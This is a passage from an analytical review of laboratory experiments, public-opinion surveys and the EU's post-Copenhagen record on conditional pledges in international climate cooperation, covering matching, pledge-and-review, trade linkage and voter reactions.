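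People reached the outcomes the theory predicts, but not quite in the way it assumes. More than 90% of offers left their makers no worse off if the others repeated theirs, but only 41% were also unexploitable when people had complete information, and 53% when they didn't. Reischmann argues that the theory is meant to predict where groups settle, not each person's choices along the way. By his measure, 14 of the 20 groups with conditional offers settled, all on efficient outcomes. Under the voluntary rule, 8 of 19 groups settled, half of them on inefficient outcomes.

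### Offers that fail to fit together

People find it harder to coordinate when they can contribute any amount. In an early trial of this general version at Heidelberg, five people had 20 points each for 40 rounds, and every point contributed returned 0.4 points to each of them. Contributions were not significantly higher with conditional offers than under a voluntary rule. In about a quarter of the rounds with conditional offers, nobody contributed anything, even though people had offered about as much as in other rounds.

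For example, suppose four people each offer 20 points if the total reaches 100, and a fifth offers 15 if it reaches 75. The total can't exceed 95, so those four offers fail. That leaves only the fifth person's 15 points, so that offer fails too. Nobody gives anything, even though everyone was willing to give at least three-quarters of their points.

In some groups in that trial, each member could make two offers, as the theory recommends, but then had to consider eight offers from the other four members. Groups whose members could make only one offer each seemed to manage better. At least one group deliberately ended a low-level arrangement and accepted a short-term loss to reach a better one, which the theory had not predicted.

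A later experiment by Oechssler and colleagues gave better results. When people had complete information, almost 80% of outcomes with two offers each were efficient, and contributions were significantly higher than under the voluntary rule. People who could make only one offer contributed less in the early rounds but about the same later. The second offer seems to have helped groups get started, which is roughly its role in the theory.

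When people had incomplete information, however, contributions with conditional offers were still fairly high and did not decline, but they were no higher than under the voluntary rule. The abstract of the 2019 working paper omits the comparison with the voluntary rule, so it gives too favourable an impression. Governments rarely know how much another government values a deal, so incomplete information is the more realistic test.

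The yes-or-no version has stronger experimental support so far, probably because its offers are much easier to fit together. Parties that want to contribute different amounts could try to reduce the risk of a mismatch by agreeing on a few standard levels in advance, or by letting everyone see and revise the offers before any take effect. They could also vote after each round on whether to keep the previous round's contributions. If everyone had to agree, the group would keep what it already had when an attempt to do better failed, and nobody could use the vote to force a contribution on anyone else.

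### Sharing costs

Buso, Di Cagno and colleagues (2025), in *Voluntary Partnerships for Equally Sharing Contribution Costs*, tested a rule that, like a matching rate, makes contributing cheaper. Participants chose how much to contribute to a public good and whether to join a partnership whose members split the cost of their contributions equally.

In a partnership of four, a member pays a quarter of the cost of each extra unit they contribute, as they would under one-for-one matching among four parties. In theory, the members of a stable partnership contribute as much as they can, and outsiders free-ride.

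Participants did not follow this prediction closely. Partnerships did not always form, and those that did were not always the best size. Partners often contributed less than the maximum, while outsiders often gave more than the minimum. A lower price therefore did not lead people to contribute as reliably as matching theory assumes.

The partners split costs equally, so they also skipped the harder stage of a matching agreement, in which they would have to choose matching rates and predict how each rate would change everyone's contributions. If people respond imperfectly to a fixed price, they will probably find it even harder to choose the rates that set the price.

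### Student diplomats

Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt (2022), in *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, used a setting closer to real diplomacy than experiments in which anonymous players invest small sums on a screen. In 2018 and 2019, they held six one-day conferences with Model United Nations associations, student groups that simulate UN meetings. The 120 delegates each represented one of nine countries or the European Union, and had prepared for almost eight hours on average.

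At each conference, the researchers randomly assigned the delegates to two committees of ten. One committee negotiated a non-binding global goal, and its members then chose their own binding emissions cuts. The other negotiated a single carbon price for 2030, 2040 and 2050 that would bind every country voting for it. In both committees, a resolution needed five votes, and the researchers assumed that any country that refused would increase its emissions by 40%. Delegates had a table showing how much each carbon price would cut emissions, so the researchers could compare the results.

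Averaged over the three dates, emissions fell by about 20% in the carbon-price committees and 5% in the others. That difference was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only six pairs of committees. The difference in 2050 was significant. In 2030, emissions were about 8% above their 2010 level in both kinds of committee, so most of the carbon-price committees' advantage came from promises about the distant future.

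On average, 93% of countries supported a binding price, compared with 80% for a resolution that let them choose their own cuts. The researchers had expected the price to get less support. The American delegates rejected the resolution on individual commitments five times out of six, often to argue that climate action was against their national interest. Those committees' results then included the assumed 40% rise in emissions, and the United States is large enough to have lowered the average considerably.

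The two committees also differed in more than the form of the commitment, although Hofmann and colleagues describe that as the only difference. They told the carbon-price delegates that a border tax on carbon would accompany the price and that countries had already agreed to a uniform price. The border tax gave exporters a reason to care about the price even if they stayed out. The delegates for Russia and Saudi Arabia argued that a high carbon price abroad, together with the border tax, threatened their fuel exports. They offered to support the resolution if the others kept the price low, and often succeeded. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a uniform price from that of the border tax.

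Including these countries also weakened the agreement. From watching the negotiations, the researchers judged that the other countries would probably have chosen much higher prices, especially for 2030, if Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States had stayed out. The EU, Japan, Canada and Australia cut their emissions more when they chose their own commitments than under the common price, while China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States cut theirs less.

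This comparison is somewhat unfair to the carbon price. The EU and Japan sometimes announced they would exceed the agreed minimum, but the researchers did not count the extra cuts. A real agreement on a minimum price would presumably let enthusiastic countries do more.

The conferences are a useful check on the Munich experiment because the delegates could talk for hours and represented real countries' interests. Their individual commitments were mostly close to those countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement, so they seem to have taken their roles seriously. But they received a flat payment of 20 euros or Swiss francs, with a cinema voucher for the best position paper, and none of them had to defend a higher fuel price at home.

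### From students to states

The Munich and Heidelberg experiments made compliance automatic and contributions easy to measure. Emissions cuts are harder to measure when countries dispute the baseline. The Model United Nations delegates did not have to carry out their promises, because the researchers calculated what would happen if they did.

Group size is another large difference. One unwilling participant can lower a uniform commitment for everyone, and a conference of nearly 200 countries will include several. Hofmann and colleagues describe an experiment by Dannenberg and co-authors in which everyone had to take part in a minimum-contribution scheme. About 60% of groups gradually raised the minimum towards the best level, but the other 40% kept it low throughout. Schmidt and Ockenfels therefore suggest starting with a climate club of a few large economies and bringing in other countries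 later through trade measures and financial support.

In all these experiments, the researchers also chose the negotiating rule. Governments would first have to agree to use it, and those that expect to do well from individual commitments may refuse. Some evidence suggests that people accept such rules when they have a choice. Hofmann and colleagues cite two experiments in which large majorities voted for a minimum contribution, though the minimum was below the efficient level. But when Kosfeld and co-authors let people create an institution that would force its members to contribute everything they had, it formed only about half the time.

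## Laboratory experiments with leaders, unenforced promises and penalties

In the Munich and Heidelberg experiments, all members of a group acted under the same rule, and in most groups a computer enforced what they had agreed. But in international negotiations, one government may make an offer and wait for the others, governments can break their promises, and those that stay out of an agreement may lose access to markets. Other experiments have added these features one at a time.

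### One leader and three followers

In *Climate Leadership by Conditional Commitments* (2018), Helland, Hovi and Sælen asked whether conditional offers could make countries' targets under the Paris Agreement more effective. In their experiment, one leader made a conditional promise to contribute to a public good, and three followers then chose their contributions simultaneously. The researchers looked at how the effect of the promise depended on its credibility and on how much the followers stood to gain if the leader kept it.

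An example shows why both the size of the leader's promise and followers' trust in it should matter. Suppose the four players have $10 each, and every dollar contributed is worth 50 cents to each of them. The leader promises to give $10 if each follower gives $5, and nothing otherwise. A follower who gives $5 gets back $2.50, so the net cost is $2.50. If the other two followers also give, the contribution brings in the leader's $10, which is worth $5 to each follower. If the leader had promised only $4, this benefit would be $2, too little to make giving worthwhile. The same is true if the leader promises $10 but the follower thinks there is only a 40% chance of getting it.

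The experiment partly supported this reasoning. Helland and colleagues found that credibility and high stakes each had a significant positive effect on contributions, but only when the leader did not gain disproportionately from the group's efforts.

Self-interest does not easily explain this exception. In the example, if everyone keeps their word, the leader finishes with $12.50 and each follower with $17.50. If each dollar contributed were worth 90 cents to the leader instead of 50, the leader would finish with $22.50, but each follower would face the same choice. The leader would also be less tempted to break the promise, since they would gain only $1 by keeping the $10, instead of $5.

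One possible explanation is that followers dislike contributing to an arrangement that mostly benefits someone else. Another is that they expect a leader with so much to gain to contribute anyway, so they don't believe the threat to give nothing. Either would be a problem for climate leadership, because the countries with the most to gain from lower emissions have the strongest reason to lead.

*Leading by Example Versus Leading by Conditional Commitment*, a conference paper by the political scientist Jon Hovi, describes an experiment in which groups of four play 16 rounds, taking turns to lead, and risk losing their savings if they miss a joint target. In one version, the leader leads by example, contributing unconditionally before the followers choose. In two others, the leader makes a binding commitment to contribute one amount if the followers do enough and another if they don't. The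 abstract describes the design but reports no results.

The two conditional versions differ in how they define "enough". One requires the followers to give at least half of their money on average, and the other requires the least generous follower to give at least half. If two followers give 80% and the third gives nothing, the average is 53%, so the first condition holds despite the free-rider. The second condition prevents this, but it lets any one follower release the leader from the more generous commitment by giving less than half.

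### A danger threshold in an uncertain place

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) studied unenforced promises in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*. They modelled the experiment on the Paris Agreement, which combines countries' own targets with a shared goal and a review of progress.

Groups of five students at the University of Magdeburg could contribute poker chips to prevent a catastrophe. Each student had five black chips worth 10 cents each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, which stood for cheap and expensive ways of limiting climate change. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, everyone lost €20. Each further chip reduced the risk of this loss by two percentage points, so the group had to contribute all 100 chips to eliminate it.

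Uncertainty about where the threshold lies makes free-riding attractive. Once a group has passed 50 chips, contributing another red chip costs a player €1 but saves that player only an expected 40 cents (2% of €20) and pays 5 cents directly, although the chip is worth €2.25 to the group as a whole. Selfish players would therefore keep their red chips, and the group can't get past 50 without those chips.

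Suppose everyone knew that the threshold was exactly 75 chips and each player had agreed to contribute 15. Anyone who kept back one red chip would save less than €1 and make a loss of €20 certain, so nobody would have a reason to defect as long as they expected the others to contribute. Uncertainty about the threshold turns this coordination problem into a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a single missing chip no longer determines the outcome.

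### Targets, pledges and grades

Each student proposed a target for the group, and the median proposal became the target. The students then announced individual pledges and made their contributions in two stages. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding, but everyone could see what the others had proposed, pledged and contributed.

Some groups had no review. In the others, students graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient) after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

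In every version, the average pledge fell short of the target and the average contribution fell short of the pledge. Reviews raised pledges much more than contributions. The review at the end worked best. With it, students contributed 19% more than without a review, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the average risk of catastrophe fell from 84% to 62%.

The reviews seem to have worked indirectly. Students who expected a review before contributing or at the end proposed targets about 13 chips higher. Higher targets went with higher pledges, which in turn went with higher expectations of what others would contribute. For each extra chip that students expected the others to give on average, they gave about 0.8 of a chip more themselves, compared with only 0.3 of a chip more for each extra chip they had pledged.

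The timing of the review also affected the grades. When students graded one another before anyone had contributed, those who pledged more got better grades. At the end, among students who had contributed the same amount, those who had pledged more got worse grades because they had fallen further short of their pledges. A review that comes too early can therefore reward people for promises they won't keep. Students also gave themselves better grades than the others gave them, and governments might do the same when judging their own climate policies.

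Of the 39 groups, 11 contributed at least 75 chips, which gave them at least an even chance of avoiding catastrophe, and six contributed too little to have any chance. Barrett and Dannenberg counted anyone who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage as a free-rider. The 11 groups averaged 0.09 free-riders, and the six averaged 1.66. Some of this difference is automatic, since a free-rider lowers the group's total. But other members also cut back in the second stage after seeing that someone had given little in the first.

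High pledges were common in groups that did well, but some groups with high pledges did badly. A pledge can persuade others to contribute, but they have a reason to stop if they discover that its maker hasn't kept it. Barrett and Dannenberg found no evidence that reviews reduced cooperation, and recommend combining reviews with stronger measures instead of dropping them.

### Making trade depend on contributions

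One stronger measure is the trade penalty used in climate clubs. Countries cooperate more easily on trade than on the climate because trade is between pairs of countries, so each can retaliate against the other without also punishing the rest.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, tested whether linking trade to the supply of global public goods would help. Their coercive trade agreement works much like Nordhaus's climate club, whose members put tariffs on outsiders, but Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg think a promise not to retaliate would not be credible, so outsiders in their version put tariffs on members in return.

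The experiment used groups of five identical players. Without the link, free trade continued whatever the players did, and a player always earned 3 tokens more by not contributing. The table shows a player's earnings with the link, for large and small gains from trade.

| Other players who contribute | Large gains: contribute | Large gains: don't | Small gains: contribute | Small gains: don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
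| 0 | 2 | 17 | 2 | 9 |
| 1 | 7 | 16 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 15 | 8 | 11 |
| 3 | 17 | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 22 | 13 | 14 | 13 |

When the gains from trade are large, a player does better by contributing if at least three of the other four do, but when the gains are small, all four have to contribute. The linked game therefore has two equilibria, one in which everyone contributes and one in which nobody does. Everyone prefers the first, but contributing is risky for a player who isn't sure what the others will do. If each of the other four is as likely to contribute as not, a player earns 3 tokens more on average by not contributing.

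Partial cooperation can be worse than none. With large gains from trade, if only two players contribute, they earn 7 tokens each and the other three earn 15 each, compared with 17 each if nobody contributes. Even with four contributors, the group earns 81 tokens, less than the 85 it earns with none, because the tariffs between the contributors and the one who holds out cost more than the extra contributions are worth.

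### Who decides to link

Six hundred students at two German universities played in groups that stayed together for 25 rounds. They chose between handing in red or black cards, with no mention of trade or public goods. After five rounds without the link, each group voted on whether to introduce it for the next five, and voted again before each later set of five.

Under the unilateral rule, a single vote imposed the link on everyone, and all players remained free to contribute or not. Under the multilateral rule, the link took effect only if three of the five players voted for it, or four when the gains from trade were small. Those who had voted for it had to contribute in all five rounds. Barrett and Dannenberg chose these thresholds so that once the link took effect, anyone who had voted against it would also do better by contributing.

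The table shows how many groups had the link after the first and last votes, and the average share of players in those groups who contributed.

| Gains from trade and voting rule | Groups linked, first vote | Contributing if linked | Groups linked, last vote | Contributing if linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, unilateral | 80% | 85% | 80% | 94% |
| Large, multilateral | 50% | 98% | 95% | 99% |
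| Small, unilateral | 100% | 58% | 75% | 72% |
| Small, multilateral | 40% | 100% | 75% | 100% |

The unilateral rule led groups to try the link sooner, but the results were less reliable. With large gains from trade, 19 of the 20 groups tried it; 15 coordinated successfully and four failed. With small gains, all 20 tried it and about half failed. After the first vote, these groups earned an average of 10.8 tokens per player in each round, slightly less than the 11.3 they had earned without the link.

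Groups rarely recovered from a failure. In 15 of 18 cases, they either kept the link and failed again or abandoned it. Under the multilateral rule, groups that had rejected the link could still adopt it later, and many did. They missed out on some contributions by waiting, but the delay did not lead to a tariff war.

The multilateral rule produced higher average earnings when the gains from trade were small. When the gains were large, average earnings did not differ significantly between the two rules, because the groups that linked early under the unilateral rule earned enough to make up for the failures. The worst-performing quarter of groups did better under the multilateral rule in both cases. A government worried about a trade war would therefore have reason to prefer the multilateral rule even if the average gain were the same.

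Voting for the link under the multilateral rule is safe if the remaining players then contribute, as theory predicts they will because it is worthwhile for them. With large gains from trade, if three players vote for the link and the other two refuse to contribute, the three earn only 12 each, less than the 17 they would get if nobody contributed. The high contribution rates show that such refusals were rare, but many players still did not vote for the link at first. Players who never used it said afterwards that they had expected others to behave in much the same way with or without it, so they may not have understood how strongly it changed everyone's incentives.

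The experiment built the tariffs into the earnings, so nobody had to decide whether to impose them, and the results can't show whether governments would carry out the threat. The players were also identical, which made it possible to calculate a threshold that suited everyone.

### The condition and the consequence

A conditional pledge might work by reassuring people that they won't contribute alone, or by penalizing those who hold back. These experiments help to separate the two explanations. Barrett and Dannenberg tested a third voting rule, under which the link again needed three or four votes but those who voted for it did not have to contribute. This worked no better than the unilateral rule. In the published version of the study, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2022) conclude that success required both agreement by a majority and a commitment that bound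 that majority.

That comparison shows the value of binding the voters, but because all the linked groups also faced tariffs, it doesn't show how well a binding threshold would have worked without them. In the Heidelberg experiment, conditional offers raised contributions without tariffs or fines. But anyone who backed out of an arrangement that needed every contributor also lost the benefit of the others' contributions, so a binding condition can itself act as a penalty. The Magdeburg pledges had neither a condition nor a penalty and achieved little.

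Gerber and Wichardt (2009) studied refundable deposits, another way to make a promise costly to break. Suppose the Magdeburg students had paid a deposit and lost part of it for every chip they kept. Contributing a red chip costs €1 and returns at least 5 cents to the contributor, so losing slightly more than 95 cents per chip would make keeping it unprofitable whatever the others did. The deposit for 15 red chips would be just over €14.25, which each student could have covered from the €19 they held in a separate fund.

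A deposit would give people who joined a reason to comply, but it would not by itself persuade anyone to join. If four students paid deposits and contributed all their chips, the fifth could expect to earn €32.25 by staying out and contributing only the cheap black chips, compared with €24 by joining. But if the scheme refunded all the deposits whenever anyone refused to pay, a selfish student who refused would expect the others to contribute nothing and would earn only €14.50, so joining would be the better choice.

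The scheme needed everyone's agreement, so one person could block it. Governments would also need to trust whoever held the money and agree on what counted as a missed contribution before anyone lost a deposit.

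## Surveys: what voters make of conditional pledges

Unlike the students in Magdeburg, an elected government has to think about its voters. Governments often make conditional offers in public when they could make them in private, and Aklin and colleagues take this as a sign that governments hope to win support in other countries. A public offer might show foreign voters that a better deal is available, make it harder for the offering government to back out, or lead voters abroad to ask why their own country is doing less. It could also backfire if voters take the condition to mean that the offering country doesn't much want to act.

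Aklin and colleagues tested this with three experiments on more than 10,000 people in October 2021, the week before the UN climate conference in Glasgow. The experiments covered Brazil, China, Germany, India, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The paper's introduction also lists Turkey, probably by mistake, since the paper gives the number of countries as ten and omits Turkey from the description of the samples and the results by country. The University of California institute that published the study in 2023 still listed it as a working paper in September 2026, and no journal version seems to have appeared.

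### An offer from another country

The first experiment told people that countries need to cut their emissions by an average of 30% by 2030, and asked what their own country should promise. Later in the survey, they read about a pledge by another country and answered again. The researchers set the size of the foreign pledge relative to each person's first answer. Someone who had said 40% would see one of these five pledges:

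| Foreign pledge | Effect on the cut people wanted at home |
|---|---|
| 30% whatever others do | Lower |
| 30% whatever others do, plus 10% if others agree to the same | Lower |
| 40% whatever others do | Used for comparison |
| 40% whatever others do, plus 10% if others agree to the same | No increase |
| 50% whatever others do | Slightly higher |

Only the unconditional pledge that went beyond what people already wanted made them more ambitious. Adding a conditional 10% to a pledge of 40% did not. People were less ambitious when the last 10% of a 40% pledge was conditional than when the whole pledge was unconditional. It made no consistent difference whether the pledge came from a country that people considered similar to their own. These results cover nine countries and exclude Germany, because a coding error made the German data unusable.

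The experiment tested a fairly weak kind of offer. In the two-country example, country 1's promise takes effect as soon as country 2 makes the same promise. In the experiment, the condition was that "other countries" agree, so people could not know whether action by their own country would be enough to meet it. The survey also described nothing that would hold the foreign country to its word. The result is therefore evidence against the vague conditional pledges that governments usually make, but it is less informative about a binding offer addressed to one country.

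Many people may also have misunderstood how a conditional pledge works. A test question described a country that would cut 20%, and another 10% if others acted, and asked how much it would cut if they didn't. Only 68% chose the correct answer, 20%, over the other option, 30%. If everyone who didn't understand guessed at random, about 36% knew the answer. The main results were similar among those who answered correctly, but nearly half of that group could have guessed.

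### A request for money

The second experiment was about pledges that depend on financial and technical help. It was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two options whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. Participants saw three pairs of imaginary developing countries and chose which country in each pair should have priority for assistance. Each country promised an unconditional cut of between 0% and 50%, and some promised another 10% if they received help. The countries also differed in income and in who would monitor the agreement.

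Aklin and colleagues then compared pledges of the same total size. When the total was low, making the last 10% conditional reduced support for helping the pledging country. A condition increased support only when the country also promised a large unconditional cut, which few developing countries do.

People tended to prefer helping countries that had pledged to act unconditionally, which is a strange way to spend money if the pledges are taken at face value. Suppose country A will cut 10% whatever happens, and country B will cut 10% only if it gets help. If donors help B, both countries cut 10%, but if they help A, only A does. People may have wanted to reward effort, or doubted that countries like B would deliver. Aklin and colleagues also point out that a country has a reason to make slow progress if that keeps the money coming. Because people had to pick one country from each pair, the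 experiment shows whom they would help first, not how much they would be willing to give.

### Conditions on a country's own pledge

In the third experiment, people chose between pledges that their own country could make. Each pledge again included an unconditional cut of 0% to 50%, and some added another 10% if other countries agreed to the same. Each pledge also specified an economic sector to focus on and an organisation to monitor progress.

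People preferred a fully unconditional pledge at low levels of ambition, but at high levels, making the last 10% conditional raised support by around 5 percentage points. The same was true in Brazil, Indonesia and Mexico, whose governments have all made conditional pledges. The paper is unclear about where the change happens. In one passage, people preferred unconditional pledges up to a total of 30%, while in another, a condition already seemed to help at 30%. Respondents had just been told that 30% was the average cut needed, so they may also have treated it as their country's fair share. A different figure might have moved the turning point.

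Aklin and colleagues conclude that conditional pledges appeal mainly to voters at home, who want their country to do its share but not other countries'. An international promise can also affect opinion in the country that makes it. Tingley (2019), in *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion*, reports that Americans supported emission controls much more in scenarios where the United States had joined the Paris Agreement. In Tingley and Tomz's *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, criticism from other countries made Americans more supportive of honouring the agreement.

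### Other countries' actions

Several other surveys have asked whether voters care what other countries do. Their results seem to conflict, but they asked about different things.

Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, began with two polls about general principles. In the United States and 12 European countries, 79% of people wanted to do as much as possible about climate change even if others did less, and 21% wanted to do only as much as others. A World Bank poll in 16 countries asked people whether their country should act if the 2009 Copenhagen conference produced an agreement, and whether it should act if there was no agreement. It found that 86% wanted their country to act either way, 8% only if there was an agreement, and 3% only if there wasn't.

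Tingley and Tomz found that people who expected action to raise energy prices supported it at least as much as those who didn't, which is some evidence that these answers were sincere. They also reanalysed an American survey in which the stated cost of a climate agreement ranged from $6 to $2,400 a year per household. People's preference for an agreement that included developing countries did not depend on the stated cost.

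Researchers asked 708 Americans what the United States should do about its use of fossil fuels if most other countries increased, maintained or reduced theirs. They scored the answers from −100, for a large increase in American use, to 100, for a large decrease. The average was 53 if other countries kept their use the same, and it did not fall if they increased it. It rose to 64 if they reduced their use a little and above 70 if they reduced it a lot. In response to a small foreign increase, 7% of participants wanted the United States to do less, but 9% wanted it to do more. The participants came from an online marketplace and 53% were Democrats, but the pattern was similar among Republicans.

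This asymmetry is a problem for conditional pledges, which combine a promise to act if others act with a threat to hold back if they don't. Voters like these would support the promise but not the threat. If country 1 offers to mitigate at 0.6 only if country 2 does the same, and country 2 refuses, country 1's voters may want to mitigate at 0.6 anyway. Country 2 then has little reason to accept the offer.

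People were much more willing to punish a polluter by cutting off trade than by raising their own country's emissions. Tingley and Tomz described a country that had said it would reduce its fossil fuel use but had increased it by a large amount. Only 3% thought the United States should respond by burning more, while 37% wanted to cut off trade. That share was 51% if the country had signed a treaty. This suggests that voters would more readily accept the kind of penalty climate clubs rely on than a return to higher emissions, although Tingley and Tomz didn't tell respondents what a trade ban would cost them.

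Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022), in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, found stronger evidence that other countries' actions affect support. They asked 6,000 people in France, Germany and the United Kingdom about a carbon tax. 53% approved if only their own country would introduce it, and 59% if other major economies would too. The difference almost disappeared among people who read that the tax would avoid only a few of the harms of climate change, but stayed about the same among those who read that it would avoid most of them. A belief that joint action works better therefore can't fully explain why people prefer it.

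In the second experiment, which included the United States, people chose between climate policy scenarios that gave the monthly cost to households at home and in other major economies. A high cost at home, such as €113 in France or $213 in the United States, reduced support by 17 percentage points compared with a low one. A very high cost reduced it by 25 points if other countries paid very little and by 21 points if they paid a great deal, so higher payments abroad offset about a sixth of the loss.

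Support got an extra boost when costs at home and abroad were exactly equal. When they differed, the size of the difference hardly mattered. This is encouraging for one-for-one matching and for a uniform common commitment, because both ask for an equal effort that people can easily recognise. But equal household costs are not the same as equal emission cuts or an equal carbon price, and a government would have to choose which kind of equality to offer. People also disliked higher costs in other countries, though only about a third as much as higher costs at home, whereas a pure free-rider would want other countries to pay more.

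Thomas Bernauer and his co-authors have mostly found that voters continue to support climate policy when other countries do little. *Climate Governance and the Paris Agreement* (Hovi and Skodvin 2016) summarises his experiment in China, which found robust support that did not depend on reciprocity. *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement* (Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer 2019) used surveys in China and the United States and reached a similar conclusion about what happens if important countries fail to cut their emissions. *Domestic provision of global public goods* (Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer 2022), a later study of the same two countries, found that other countries' behaviour does matter, but only in some circumstances.

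Most of these results are consistent with each other. Voters seem to respond more to other countries' decisions to introduce a tax, which Bechtel's respondents considered, than to countries that let the others down, which Bernauer's considered. A conditional pledge differs from both, because the country making it has not yet acted and may never have to. Of these studies, only Aklin's experiment tested such a pledge directly, and it found no gain in support abroad.

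### The domestic-conflict objection

*Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (Aklin and Mildenberger, 2020) raised a broader objection to the theory behind conditional pledges, arguing that conflict within countries over who gains and who loses explains climate politics better than free-riding between countries. The two-country example treats each country as a single player. But if most of the cost of moving from 0.3 to 0.6 falls on coal producers and they can block the policy, the deal will fail even though the country as a whole would gain. A better offer from abroad would not help unless it changed what the coal producers wanted or how much power they had.

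The surveys lend this view some support. If most voters want their country to act whatever other countries do, voters' fear of foreign free-riding can't be the main obstacle. Tingley and Tomz suggest that governments might still do so little because interest groups are blocking action, or because leaders are holding back to extract concessions from other countries. The first is domestic conflict and the second is international bargaining, and researchers can't tell them apart by surveying voters.

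Bechtel and colleagues accept that domestic opposition is a major obstacle, but argue that other countries' policies still affect public support. In their survey, approval of a carbon tax was statistically indistinguishable from 50% when one country acted alone, and clearly above 50% when others joined. An international agreement could therefore help supporters of a carbon tax win the domestic debate.

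Unconditional preferences in these surveys are also consistent with the free-rider theory. In the two-country example, a selfish country chooses 0.3 whatever the other country does. A committed environmentalist and a pure free-rider both ignore what other countries do and differ only in how much they contribute. Evidence of unconditional preferences therefore counts against the idea that voters are conditional cooperators, as many people are in laboratory experiments, but it doesn't show that governments aren't free-riding.

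### Voters and negotiators

Few voters follow the details of treaties, and Aklin and colleagues acknowledge that people probably pay less attention to conditional pledges in real life than in a survey that presents one to them. They also suggest that governments may aim these pledges at interest groups or officials abroad, who would notice a new offer and could act on it. Their experiments cannot rule out either possibility.

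Elected officials can underestimate their constituents' support for climate action, as earlier research cited by Pereira et al. (2025) shows. A government that does so might insist on a condition its voters don't need, or reject a foreign offer they would have accepted.

Governments, like the voters in these surveys, apparently respond more to action than to promises. Aklin and colleagues cite work by Sam Rowan, who found that countries make more ambitious pledges when their trading partners adopt more climate policies, but not when those partners only make more ambitious pledges.

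The other, described in Lab Manager, is a survey of more than 800 diplomatic and scientific experts who had registered for UN climate conferences. Astrid Dannenberg, one of the researchers, had expected the experts to find ambitious pledges less credible. Inside Climate News' *Is the Paris Agreement Working?* reports that they found such pledges more credible, and Europe's the most credible. But European countries may be both more ambitious and more trusted because their political institutions are stronger, so a government elsewhere couldn't count on being believed just because it had promised more or dropped its conditions.

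## The record of explicit conditional pledges since Copenhagen

The European Union, whose pledges the surveyed experts found most credible, also made the largest offer by any developed country to cut more if others did. In 2007, EU leaders committed to cutting emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2020, and to 30% below if two conditions held. The EU repeated this offer in 2010. EUbusiness' *Analysis of options to move beyond 20% greenhouse gas emission reductions* (2010), a briefing on work by the European Commission, gives the conditions: other developed countries had to commit to "comparable emission reductions", and the more advanced developing countries had to "contribute adequately" according to their responsibilities and capabilities.

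The Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009 ended without a binding treaty. A group of leaders instead agreed the Copenhagen Accord, under which developed countries were to send the UN their targets, and developing countries their planned actions, by the end of January 2010. *European Union Maintains Current Carbon Emissions Offer* (Harrison, 2010) quoted a draft of the EU's letter, which called the 20% cut an "independent" target and repeated the 30% offer in almost the same words as before.

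### Who would judge "comparable" and "adequate"

Neither version of the EU's pledge put a number on "comparable" or "adequate", or named anyone outside the EU to decide whether other countries had met the conditions. EU environment ministers had agreed on criteria for comparing developed countries in March 2009, and the European Commission applied them in its *Analysis of options to move beyond 20% greenhouse gas emission reductions* (2010). It found Japan's offer in line with the criteria and the American one too low, because the United States could afford more, had done less so far and had a more carbon-intensive economy. The EU was therefore using its own criteria to judge whether it had to make a larger cut.

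Other governments had grounds to dispute the verdict. The table compares some of the pledges for 2020 using two different base years.

| Pledge | Compared with 1990 | Compared with 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, unconditional | −20% | −13% |
| EU, conditional | −30% | −24% |
| United States | −3% | −17% |
| Japan | −25% | −30% |
| Russia, highest offer | −25% | +18% |

The American offer was tiny when measured from 1990, but when measured from 2005 it was larger than the EU's unconditional pledge, though smaller than its conditional one. Russia's highest offer was a quarter below 1990 levels but would have let its emissions rise, because they had already collapsed along with the Soviet economy.

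The accounting rules, which countries had not yet agreed on, mattered even more. The developed countries' pledges added up to a cut of 12% to 18% from 1990 levels. Russia, Ukraine and some EU members expected to have billions of unused emission allowances from the Kyoto Protocol, and the Commission calculated that carrying these over could shrink the cut to between 6% and 11%. Existing rules on credits for forests would reduce it by about another percentage point. With the most lenient forest rules, the pledges could amount to anything from a 2% cut to a 3% increase.

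### Why the EU stayed at 20%

In May 2010, the Commission published its estimate of the cost of the higher target. The recession had brought EU emissions down to about 14% below 1990 levels, so the estimated cost of the 20% target in 2020 had fallen from at least €70 billion a year to €48 billion. Raising the target to 30% would cost another €33 billion, or about 0.2% of GDP. Cleaner air would offset €6.5 billion to €11 billion of that, so the long-run benefits to the climate and European industry would have to be worth at least €22 billion to justify the higher target.

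The Commission did not propose the move, saying others had not met the conditions. TerraDaily's *EU cools rhetoric on deeper unilateral emissions cuts* (2010), a report by the news agency AFP, describes an earlier draft that had leaned towards a deeper cut whatever other countries did. Germany and France objected the day before publication, while Britain supported the idea. The final text contained a new sentence saying the conditions were "clearly not met", and the climate commissioner, Connie Hedegaard, said any increase would be a political decision for EU leaders.

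The EU never adopted the 30% target for 2020. The documents show that the Commission considered the conditions unmet and that two of the largest member states opposed adopting the target unless they were met, but not which of these was decisive. The French industry minister said the EU was ready to adopt 30% if other major economies made comparable promises. Because the EU never judged that they had, he and his colleagues never had to show that it was ready. By then, opponents of a deeper cut were using the condition as an argument against it.

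The debate also exposed a weakness in the offer. Because the Commission was arguing that a deeper cut was worthwhile in itself, some governments may have expected the EU to make it without their offering anything in return. Others may have doubted that the EU would make it at all, because only the 20% target was binding in EU law. This account of how other governments reacted is an inference.

### Australia, Norway and a chain of conditions

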